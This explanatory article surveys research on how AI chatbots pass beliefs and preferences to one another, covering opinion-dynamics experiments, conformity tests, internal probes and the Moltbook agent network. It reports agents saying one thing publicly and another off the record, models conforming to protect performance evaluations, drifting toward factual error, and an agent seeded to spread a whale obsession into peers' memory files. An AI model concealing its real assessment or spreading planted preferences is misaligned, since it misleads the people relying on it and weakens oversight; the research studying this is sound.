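# How AI chatbots pass beliefs and preferences to one another

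## What it means for one chatbot to pass a belief or preference to another

A chatbot passes a belief or preference to another when the second chatbot reads what the first has written and then gives answers closer to the first one's. Most research on this effect dates from 2025 and 2026. The effect matters in practice because people increasingly rely on several chatbots working together, and a mistake or fixation in one may spread to the others.

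Suppose two chatbots discuss whether the government should subsidise electric cars. Beforehand, a tester asks each to rate the statement that subsidies are the fastest realistic way to cut carbon emissions from transport, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One answers 6 and the other answers 2. After they exchange arguments, the tester repeats the question, and the chatbot that answered 6 now answers 3.

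*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) reports a larger version of this discussion, with ten chatbots at a time. Each chatbot had a one-sentence description of the person it was to play. Some of these people were firmly for the subsidies and some were firmly against. In each of 20 rounds, every chatbot read the others' statements from the previous round, wrote its own, and then rated six fixed claims about the policy. The researchers combined the six ratings into one score between −1 (against) and +1 (for). Three of the claims favour subsidies and three oppose them, so a chatbot that agreed with everything would score zero. When all ten ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, only 60% finished on the side they had started on. When they answered the same questions each round without the discussion, every one stayed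 on its side. Ten copies of OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 stayed on their starting sides with or without the discussion.

A change like the one in the Claude group is a transfer, meaning that one model's stated views shift toward another's because of the other's output. The Claude chatbots' scores moved by 0.51 on average with discussion and by 0.26 without it, so the other chatbots can account for only part of the movement. Even that part may not come purely from reading the others, because the chatbots in the version without discussion also wrote no statements of their own.

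### Models, contexts and agents

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces replies by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model is first trained on a huge amount of writing, then goes through post-training, which makes it helpful and agreeable to talk to. It may also be agreeable when it talks to another chatbot. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to and to drift toward consensus.

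A conversation changes a model's context, meaning the text the model reads when it writes a reply, but not its weights. Each new message joins the context, and the model bases its next reply on all of it. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) write a model's reply as f(C, O), where f is the model, C is what it already has about the task, and O is what the other model wrote. The other model's influence is whatever difference O makes to the reply, whether or not O contains a good argument or any argument.

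Whoever deploys a model can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of its context. The system prompt often includes a persona, a character or point of view for the model to adopt. Researchers can use personas to make models disagree. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of one model, with identical weights, system prompts that pushed them toward opposite options in the same decision. The copies then talked for ten rounds. Each had the whole conversation so far in its context, except that the researchers cut the explicit choice of option A or B from the end of every reply, leaving only the arguments. If one copy switched to the other's option, it did so because of the text alone.

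An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps, usually with some form of memory and tools, such as a way to run code or send messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or work on a shared task. An agent's peers are the other agents in its system.

### Beliefs and preferences

A stated belief is a claim that can be true or false, such as "this sentence is sarcastic" or "human activity is the main cause of climate change". A stated preference is a like, dislike or choice with no correct answer. Both are "stated" because people can directly observe only the model's answers, and a change in those answers may not mean its views have changed.

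The distinction determines what a researcher can conclude from a change. Laustsen and colleagues had models judge whether a text was sarcastic and whether its sentiment was positive or negative, and answer yes-or-no commonsense questions. In the first round, two models answered separately. In the second, one of them saw the other's contrary answer and explanation, then answered again. The items have reference answers, so researchers can check whether switching to the other model's answer was an improvement.

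A chatbot's belief can also become less accurate by degrees. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) had pairs of models debate the cause of climate change for 20 rounds and rate their position from 0 (natural processes) to 6 (human activity). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not assigned a side, averaged 4.72 before its debates. When its opponent was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, it ended on average 0.93 points closer to natural processes. Human activity is the main cause of climate change, so this was a shift toward error.

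A change in preference can't be scored as right or wrong. Qian (2026) used political and social opinion questions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* and points out that a model is not necessarily correct to hold its position or mistaken to change it. When a question has a checkable answer, a group of chatbots can converge on the member who is right, though it may instead converge on the one who sounds most confident. Matters of taste have no such answer, so a researcher can measure how far the preferences moved and toward whom, but not whether the group did better as a result.

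Changes of preference can still be harmful. Some choices in the experiment by Simhi and colleagues set an assigned business goal against avoiding harm to other people. If another model persuades a chatbot to favour the goal, the chatbot has made no factual error, but few companies would be indifferent to the change.

Agents can also disagree for different reasons on subjective and objective questions. The experiments in *Physics of Agents* (2026) used groups of 32 agents, each with its own persona. The personas varied in personal preferences for subjective questions and in competence for objective ones. When competence varies, less informed agents could reasonably defer to better informed ones. It is much less obvious why an agent should defer to another that simply has different preferences.

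Policy questions, the most common material in this research area's opinion experiments, mix beliefs and preferences. One of the six claims in the electric-car survey is that subsidies mainly benefit richer buyers who would have bought such a car anyway, which data could in principle settle. Another, that the market should set the pace at which electric cars replace petrol ones, is a preference about policy. Because the survey combines responses to both kinds of claim into one score, a Claude chatbot's move from one side of the scale to the other doesn't by itself show whether the chatbot now gives different facts or different priorities.

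Das and colleagues measured preferences and beliefs separately. They built 3,200 agents on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with personas drawn from a survey of Canadian adults' skills, and had them rate 20 policies in Canada's national AI strategy. Each agent rated, from 1 to 6, its support for a policy, how well the policy would improve adults' understanding of AI, and how likely its persona was to benefit. The agents placed 99.5% of their support ratings in the upper half of the scale, compared with 35.9% of their effectiveness ratings. An agent could support a policy while expecting it to achieve little, and a single question would not have shown this.

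The researchers then picked 1,533 pairs in which one agent had rated a policy low on all three scales and the other had rated it high, and let each agent speak up to five times. The two usually left their disagreement unresolved and spelled out conditions, such as what taking part would cost people or whether people could exercise the rights on offer. Models can therefore respond to each other at length without passing on much of their views.

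### Three places a change can sit

The first place a passed belief can be held is the model's context. If a model has read forty messages about climate change, they influence its replies only while they remain there. Siahkamari and colleagues began every debate with a fresh context, so a copy of Gemini that had moved a full point in one debate entered the next unaffected by the first.

The second is a memory file, an ordinary text file that an agent writes to and that its software loads into the context in a later session. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. An agent's owner can configure it through files such as SOUL.md and USER.md, and an optional file, MEMORY.md, carries information from one session to the next. Without some such memory, an agent typically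 starts each session blank. Adding a note to the file doesn't change the model, which simply reads the note at the start of the next session. An owner who finds the note can delete it.

The third place is the weights. If a developer trains a model on text that expresses some view, the view can become part of how the model predicts, with no message or note to prompt it. The view is then present in every conversation and every copy of the model until further training removes it, because there is no line of text to find and delete.

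A single preference can pass through all three. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt that combined a deep love of whales with a drive to spread it. That agent could only send direct messages. In a run with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, it wrote to its peers about whale culture and asked what they felt about the subject. They replied in similar terms and soon began planning a project to preserve whale sounds. At this stage the preference existed only in the agents' contexts, so clearing those would have removed it.

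Near the end, the researchers warned the agents that their contexts were about to be wiped and gave each one a last turn to write in its MEMORY.md. Agents wrote about the whale project in these files. An agent that opened such a file in its next session would have whales in its context from the start, without any peer mentioning them, so an idea can outlast the conversation it came from and spread further.

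The experiment didn't change any model's weights, but a developer could do so by training a new model on what these agents wrote. The new model might then speak warmly of whales to people who never mentioned them. The writing might not need to be about whales, since in subliminal learning a model picks up another model's trait by training on output that has no visible connection to that trait.

The whale case shows that the first two steps can happen. It is poor evidence of how often they would happen unprompted, because the researchers had evolved the system prompt over successive generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

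### Where models meet

Coding is currently the most common setting for multi-agent systems, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues. In February 2026, Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* described the new agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a lead agent assigns parts of a job to teammates that work in parallel and coordinate with one another. Simhi and colleagues note that agents also debate and review each other's output, sometimes with no human involved. Laustsen and colleagues list healthcare and scientific discovery among the fields that now use multi-agent systems. An agent that reviews a peer's answer is especially exposed to the peer's influence, because the answer is already in its context when it forms a judgment.

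Moltbook is a looser setting, a social network for AI agents laid out like Reddit. It launched in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post in topic-based forums called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down, while humans are supposed only to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) explains that people create an agent on their own computer and then direct it to join.

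For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents between January 27 and October 6, 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked at around 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that, though the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts a day at the end of the period.

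Moltbook is appealing for studying how views pass between models because it is a real site that nobody built as an experiment, but the activity on it is hard to interpret. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered at the time, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an account was really acting on its own. Two agents that voice the same opinion may have influenced each other, or they may have the same owner and instructions.

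*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, describes most exchanges on Moltbook as one-way broadcasts. Only about 45,500 of the roughly 184,000 accounts in its dataset ever wrote a comment. De Marzo and colleagues found that even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three deep. An agent on Moltbook is therefore much more likely to read a peer's post in passing than to argue with that peer at length.

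It is also unclear whether the agents bring settled tastes to the site. Li and colleagues tried to predict which submolts an agent would join next, and the agent's public description of itself did not help. Recommending the most popular submolts worked better than some methods designed to learn each agent's preferences. The more detailed persona and memory files might have been more informative, but those stay on the owners' machines. Researchers who study Moltbook see the posts and not the files, so when an agent starts to write differently, they usually cannot tell whether the change is in its context, in its memory file or in a new model that its owner has switched to.

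## How researchers tell whether a model's view has changed

An observer of Moltbook sees only what agents post, but in an experiment a researcher can question a model before and after it reads another model's output and compare the answers. Most studies of transfer use some form of this method. It is simple, but the results can mislead in two ways. A model's answer can depend on how the question is worded, for instance if the model tends to agree with any statement it is given. Its answer can also change when the researcher repeats the question, even if no other model is involved.

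### Agreeing with everything

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence bias. A chatbot with this habit might agree both that electric-car subsidies are worth their cost and that the money would do more good elsewhere. If a debate made the chatbot more likely to agree with any statement, a researcher who asked only about the first claim would wrongly conclude that it had come to favour subsidies.

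Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void, and then reworded them as yes-or-no questions. In English, the models tended to answer "no". Four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. The models were classifying texts rather than giving opinions, so the tendency to answer "no" may not carry over to opinion surveys. Still, researchers can't assume that a model is biased toward agreement and correct its answers on that basis.

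The usual defence is reverse wording, in which some statements favour a position and others oppose it. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used three statements of each kind in the electric-car survey, and agents rated each one from 1 to 7. If all six count equally, the opinion score is

x = (sum of pro ratings − sum of contra ratings) / 18

Dividing by 18, the largest possible difference (three ratings of 7 on one side and three of 1 on the other), keeps the score between −1 and +1. If an agent rates the pro statements 6, 6 and 5 and the contra statements 2, 3 and 2, the totals are 17 and 7. The score is then 10/18, or about 0.56, which is moderately in favour. An agent that rates every statement 6 scores 0 because the two totals are equal.

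An agent that has no opinion and rates every statement 4 also scores 0, so the score alone can't distinguish having no opinion from agreeing with everything. This mattered little in practice, because agents gave all six statements the same rating in only 1% to 1.5% of surveys, and those that rated the pro statements higher almost always rated the contra statements lower.

### Answers that move on their own

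Reverse wording doesn't address the second trap, which is that a model may change its answer simply because it is asked to reconsider. Hu and Qu (2026) measured this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, using six small open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then read a request to double-check and give a final answer. The models abandoned 10.3% of the answers they had first got right. When the request was six lines of neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully, the figure rose to 19.7%. No peer took part in either test, so none of these changes can be attributed to peer influence.

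When Hu and Qu also inserted six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised this to 79.4%, while attributing them to numbered but otherwise anonymous people lowered it to 57.4%. If another model had written the lines, the change would still be a transfer, because that model's output caused it. But most of the change shouldn't be described as deference to a peer, since the unattributed lines had nearly the same effect.

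Chance is one reason a chatbot's answer can change without a peer's influence. A chatbot normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it may answer the same question differently the second time. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to account for this that wouldn't work on people. The researchers asked a model to fill in a blank many times in separate trials, first alone and then after it had seen other participants' answers, and compared the two distributions of answers.

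Another reason is that the model's own earlier answers are part of its context. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the model's first answer, either yes or no, and found that changing this one word shifted the model's answer to the second question. An agent that rates six statements in every round, with its previous ratings in view, could be influenced by each of those ratings in the same way.

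Long conversations can also make ratings drift in one direction. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients who filled in a symptom questionnaire. Their scores barely differed between separate conversations, but four of the five models' scores rose gradually within a neutral conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports similar drift when models rate their own state. Over ten turns, a small Llama model raised its rating of its wellbeing by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9, while a measurement of the corresponding state inside the model moved slightly the other way. Opinion studies rely on the same kind of rating, though for views on policy rather than wellbeing. A model's ratings can also differ from what it argues in the conversation.

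### The no-discussion control

Researchers can measure how much agents' answers change without discussion by running a control in which agents answer the same questions the same number of times but never hear from one another. The same amount of change would probably have happened in the discussion version anyway, so researchers can attribute only the difference between the two versions to discussion.

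In the electric-car experiment, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested six models, with all the agents in a group running on the same one. Most groups had ten agents and ran for 20 rounds. The researchers first gave the agents personas with moderately firm views, from a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical to a technology optimist who already drives one. They measured disagreement within a group as the standard deviation of its opinion scores, which is zero when the scores are identical and larger when they are far apart. Every group started with a standard deviation of 0.47.

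After 20 rounds of discussion, the spread of views among ten Claude Opus 5 agents had fallen to 0.16. This isn't evidence that they persuaded one another, because the spread fell to 0.14 in a control without discussion. Presumably each agent drifted from its persona toward the model's default position, which was the same for all ten because they ran on the same model.

Discussion made much more difference for GPT-4.1 than for Claude Opus 5. The spread among GPT-4.1 agents fell only to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without it, a difference of 0.26, while the difference for Claude Opus 5 was almost zero. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the Claude agents influenced each other more. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended up 0.09 further apart with discussion than in the control.

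The researchers then gave five of the models more committed personas, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity and the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. Without discussion, every agent on every model finished on its starting side. The table shows the results with discussion and how far the average agent's score moved in each version.

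| Model | Agents that kept their side, with discussion | Average movement with discussion | Average movement without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 | +0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 | +0.25 |

Of Claude Opus 5's agents, 60% kept their side and 20% crossed the midpoint to the opposite side. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues don't explain what happened to the remaining 20%, but those agents probably ended up neutral, at exactly zero. GPT-4.1's agents kept their sides partly by becoming more extreme. The average for those in favour of subsidies rose from 0.67 to 0.91.

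In a further version, each agent named the peers it took seriously and then heard only from them. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers whose scores were close to their own, and the group stayed more divided than when everyone heard everyone, with a spread of 0.44. Claude Opus 5 agents showed no such preference, and their spread fell to 0.17. Discussion could keep a group divided in these experiments, but no group on any model became divided when all its agents started out neutral.

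The paper points out that its control stopped agents from both reading and writing statements, and writing an argument might make an agent's next rating more or less extreme even if no other agent reads it. A version in which agents wrote statements but never saw anyone else's would separate the two effects. The study is also small, with three to five runs per condition, and both of its topics were economic policies. The six models fell in roughly the same order from most to least divided on the second topic, a four-day working week, which suggests the differences between them aren't specific to electric cars.

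### Whether actions change too

Researchers can use a control to establish that discussion changed a model's answer. It is harder to tell whether the model's view changed, but one way is to check whether the model also acts differently.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a model's stated position and its behaviour, gave it something to discuss or read, and then measured both again. To measure its stated position, they had the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure its behaviour, they gave it a task that involved choosing among software tools, where each choice implied a position. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might or might not pick a vegan restaurant when booking a meal. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the action reflected.

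In the debates, two models from different companies took opposite sides for ten rounds. The topics were moral dilemmas and requests that one model would normally accept and the other refuse. After open debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices of action. When its opponent used a set persuasion technique, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7% of its stated positions, but its choices of action changed only slightly more than in open debate.

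In the reading experiments, the model read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, without anyone trying to persuade it, and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its actions, the largest stated shift of the six models tested. The positions generally moved toward the politics of the text. Specific arguments on the survey topics don't seem to explain the shifts. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic in a set of conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time.

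Changes in the models' behaviour only loosely matched changes in their stated views. After debating, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 44.4% of its stated positions but 23.9% of its actions, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 40.0%. A researcher who only asked questions would therefore have overestimated the change in DeepSeek's behaviour and underestimated the change in Claude's. In tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the stated change came in the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

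Even if a model's words and actions changed by equal percentages, it might have changed its words on one topic and its actions on another. The headline figures are also before-and-after comparisons that don't subtract answers that would have changed anyway. Hu and Qu got a 10% change by repeating a question to much smaller models. A similar rate here wouldn't account for most of GPT-5's 54.7%, but it could account for much of the change in models that changed less, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which changed 6.7% of its stated positions after reading.

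### Answers in public and in private

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people, who may go along with a group without being convinced. They distinguish informational conformity, in which a person treats other people's answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which a person goes along to avoid conflict or win acceptance. Someone who conforms for informational reasons should give the same answer in private, but someone who conforms for normative reasons may not.

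Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested this with a trivial choice. The prompt told each model that it was voting on whether to display apples or bananas in a room, that it privately preferred one, and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when their own names were on the ballots than when the vote was anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more once the prompt added that the vote would affect its performance evaluation. The colleagues' opinions were the same in every version, so the information in them can't explain the extra conformity.

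Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, collected a public and a private answer at every turn. Two agents on the same model discussed a decision, such as whether to promote an employee. Before each public statement, the agent gave an off-the-record response, having been told in its prompt that the other agent would never see it. When the agents were under no particular pressure to agree, their public and private responses supported different decisions 2.8% of the time. When the prompt made open disagreement risky for an agent, for instance because it owed its position to a sponsor, the figure rose to 39.9%. One agent explained off the record that it had backed a promotion out of respect for its sponsor's influence, although it considered the evidence still too weak.

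The ten models varied widely around that average. When the pressure came from a past favour, Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted its public decision 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 9.3% of the time. A researcher who read only the public discussion would therefore overestimate agreement among Gemini agents far more than among Claude agents.

In larger groups, agents can hide their opinion even when most of the group shares it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents in a discussion of a policy such as a compulsory return to the office. Sixteen had a system prompt that gave them a private belief against the policy, and YS first asked them privately for their honest opinion. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents then made neutral or supportive statements in the group. Their prompts had encouraged them to fit in and told them that others seemed to approve,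 but when both instructions were removed, the range was still 52% to 92%.

These figures probably overstate how many agents hid an opinion. YS counted agents that said nothing either way as conforming, and it asked for their private opinions only before the discussion, so some may have changed their minds during it. The private belief was also just a line in the prompt, so an agent that left it out of the discussion may have been concealing a view or giving more weight to other parts of its context.

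Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress that an off-the-record answer doesn't directly show what a model believes either. The answer is still output, written in response to a prompt that promises confidentiality. In much human writing, characters say one thing in a meeting and another in confidence, and a model trained on that writing could reproduce the pattern without having a private opinion.

### Looking inside the model

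Some researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text instead of asking the model for its view. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, but the word "Spain" never appears in the conversation. After the model answered correctly, several scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again.

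As the model began that second answer, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. They checked whether the original intermediate step ranked among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated step. The original step clearly did so in three of four small open-weight models, even among agents that had given in to their peers. The gap was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and a little over 20 for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 E4B. For Llama 3.1 8B it was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the model's own first answer.

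Some agents that said "Rome" were still working out "Spain". When the researchers artificially strengthened the original step in the two Qwen models, the original answer came back in up to 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated step. This suggests that those agents had changed their answer but kept what they needed to reach the old one. As Ni and Zou acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agents still believed the old answer. A weak signal doesn't show that an agent was convinced either, because the signal also nearly vanished in most of the models when a coordinator simply ordered them to give a particular answer.

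Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5-4B much more likely to give in to three peers, raising the rate from 8% of questions to 89%. Two before-and-after studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how easily it is swayed, only because one left the first answer in the context and the other cleared it.

### The role-play objection

A more basic objection is that there may be no view to change. A language model produces a plausible continuation of the text in front of it. If the text is a debate that one speaker is losing, that could be a concession, and if it is a meeting where everyone agrees, it could be more agreement. On this account, an apparent change of mind is part of the scene the model is continuing rather than a change in the model's own view. Murray Shanahan and others argued more generally in 2023 for understanding chatbots as role-players.

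The best evidence for the objection comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise whether the model represents an answer as factual. They then had Gemma 3 process conversations in which a chatbot makes unusual claims, for example that it is conscious. By the end, the probe's classification of answers about the chatbot's consciousness had reversed, while its classification of answers about basic science had hardly changed. The effect was much the same when a different model had written the conversation, but much weaker when the text was a story clearly labelled as science fiction.

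In one script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious. As Gemma processed the script, its internal representation of the facts reversed each time the speaker changed. A settled belief wouldn't do this, and Lampinen and colleagues consider the results consistent with a model playing whichever role the conversation calls for.

Role-play doesn't always change what a model internally represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe to check how they represented claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time a system prompt told it to, but its internal representation of what was true changed little. Some kinds of further training changed it much more. Since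 a model can play a role convincingly with or without an internal shift, a shift detected by a probe can't settle whether the model has adopted a view or is playing a part.

The objection also complicates any experiment that uses personas. In the electric-car study, a prompt assigned the Claude agents their starting opinions, so when a committed opponent of subsidies softened, it was departing from its role. The scores don't show whether the model played the role badly or played a person who listens to arguments.

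The main reply to the objection that a model may only be playing a role is that its behaviour can still change. Geng and colleagues gave their models no personas, and the models chose different tools after a debate. If an agent books a different restaurant or accepts a request it would have refused an hour earlier, the consequences are the same whether it was convinced or playing a role. The difference does help predict how long the change will last. A role that depends on the conversation should end when the context is cleared, unless the agent has written it into a memory file. Geng and colleagues tested their models only immediately after the debate or reading, so their results don't show how soon the effect would fade.

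## How a single message changes another model's answer

Geng and colleagues changed models' answers with ten rounds of debate or tens of thousands of words of reading, but a single short message can be enough. Suppose a model has to judge whether the comment "Great, another meeting" is sarcastic. On its own, it answers "sarcastic". It then reads another model's answer, "literal", with a one-sentence explanation, and answers again. The comment has not changed, so if the new answer is "literal", the other model's message is the most likely cause.

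### Why the added text matters

Another model's message becomes part of the context a model uses to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Models learn these probabilities largely from human writing, in which people often accept an answer after someone gives a reason for it. An argument for the answer "literal" can therefore make a model more likely to reply "literal".

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured these probabilities in three small open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. They stopped a model just before it wrote the letter of its chosen option and read off the probability of each letter. If X is the model's earlier answer and Y is the peer's, the model's leaning toward the peer is

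m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The value m is negative when the model favours its own answer and positive when it favours the peer's. Suppose a model gives its own answer, X, a probability of 80% and the peer's answer, Y, 10%, so that m is about −2.1. If a message changes these to 30% and 60%, m rises to about 0.7 and the model will probably switch. If they change only to 50% and 40%, the model will probably repeat its old answer, and a researcher who looked only at answers would miss the effect.

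The message affects the answer mostly through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier words as it computes the next one. When Batra and colleagues blocked the attention paths from the message, its influence almost disappeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. About a fifth of the influence remained in Qwen3.5-9B, which also carries information forward in a running summary that this blocking doesn't affect.

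When a model changes its answer after reading a peer's message, much of the reasoning it writes before answering seems to justify a switch that the message has already made likely. To test this, the researchers took cases in which a model had changed its answer and made it answer again before it had written any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the new one 65.4% of the time when the model had seen a peer's message, compared with 22.3% when it had changed its answer without seeing any peers. The figures were 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma, and 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama. A model's account of why it changed its answer is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

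### Measuring the shift

Laustsen and colleagues studied single messages between different models, using 238,682 texts from the sarcasm, sentiment and commonsense tasks. They tested seven open-weight models, listed here with their sizes in billions (B) of weights: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) and GPT-OSS 20B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

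Each model labelled a text ten times alone. The listener then chose again, also ten times, with its own earlier label and explanation in view beside the peer's opposing ones. The repetitions turn a yes-or-no switch into a change in probability. For a label y, the shift is

Δ(y) = p(y after a peer argues for y) − p(y alone)

The influence score for a text is the sum of the positive shifts toward its two possible labels. In the simplest case, the listener always answers "sarcastic" on its own and the peer always answers "literal". If the listener answers "literal" in six of ten trials after seeing the peer's message, the score is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

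A less consistent listener might answer "sarcastic" in seven of ten trials and "literal" in three. If the peer also gives both labels, the researchers can test both directions. The listener might then answer "sarcastic" in nine of ten trials when the peer argues for it, a shift of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and "literal" in eight of ten when the peer argues for that, a shift of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The influence score is the sum of the two shifts, 0.7. The highest possible score is 1, because the listener could shift by at most 0.3 toward "sarcastic" and 0.7 toward "literal".

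A model's susceptibility is its average influence score as the listener, and its persuasiveness is its average score as the peer. Both averages give equal weight to each kind of disagreement, such as between two consistent models or between two inconsistent ones, even when that kind is rare, so they don't show how much change to expect on a typical text.

The experiment also didn't test whether listeners would change their answers if asked to reconsider without hearing from a peer. As in Hu and Qu's tests, some of the change may therefore come from the request to reconsider. Listeners almost never switched when the peer agreed with them, but agreement could have steadied their answers.

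### Listeners matter more than speakers

Most pairings of the four largest models had influence scores above 0.5. The table shows each listener's average score when the peer was a different model.

| Listener | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

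Whether a message changed a model's answer depended more on the model receiving it than on the model sending it. Across models and tasks, susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness. The most susceptible model, Gemma 27B, was also highly persuasive.

Gemma's high susceptibility is surprising because its labels were so consistent when it worked alone. On the sarcasm task, it labelled 99.95% of texts consistently according to the paper's main text, or 97.9% according to its table, yet its susceptibility was 0.89, including pairings with a copy of itself. GPT-OSS 20B gave mixed labels to 58% of the sarcasm texts and was the least susceptible model.

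One explanation is that a model can answer consistently because it favours one label, whether or not that label is correct. Gemma labelled about 92% of the texts sarcastic every time, although only around half of them were. Such a model will look certain, but it may have little basis for its answer on any particular text.

Larger models were not reliably more persuasive. Within a model family, they were more persuasive on average, but mainly because of pairings between two copies of the same model. When a large and a small model disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the larger ones. Small Qwen models, however, had little effect on large ones.

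Whether a listener is swayed more by a copy of itself than by other models depends on the model and the task. On sarcasm, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.67 with its own copy as the peer but averaged 0.14 with other models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two copies can disagree only on texts that the model labels inconsistently. On texts where both the listener and the peer were inconsistent, GPT-OSS still scored only 0.14 to 0.21 with other models on sarcasm. On sentiment, the difference nearly vanished, as it scored 0.79 with its own copy and 0.68 to 0.80 with other models.

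### Answers that harden under opposition

Sometimes a listener became less likely to give the peer's answer after reading the argument for it. Laustsen and colleagues call this backfiring and score it separately, from 0 to −1. It happened in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense and 7% on sentiment, though the rate exceeded 40% for some pairings. Backfiring tended to be stronger when the peer was a smaller model, perhaps because smaller models gave poorer explanations.

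Qwen 72B had the strongest backfiring on all three tasks. When Llama 70B opposed it on sarcasm, Qwen had an influence score of only 0.13 and a backfiring score of −0.58. But when the researchers removed Qwen's own earlier answer from its context, its influence score rose to 0.76 and its backfiring score moved to −0.03.

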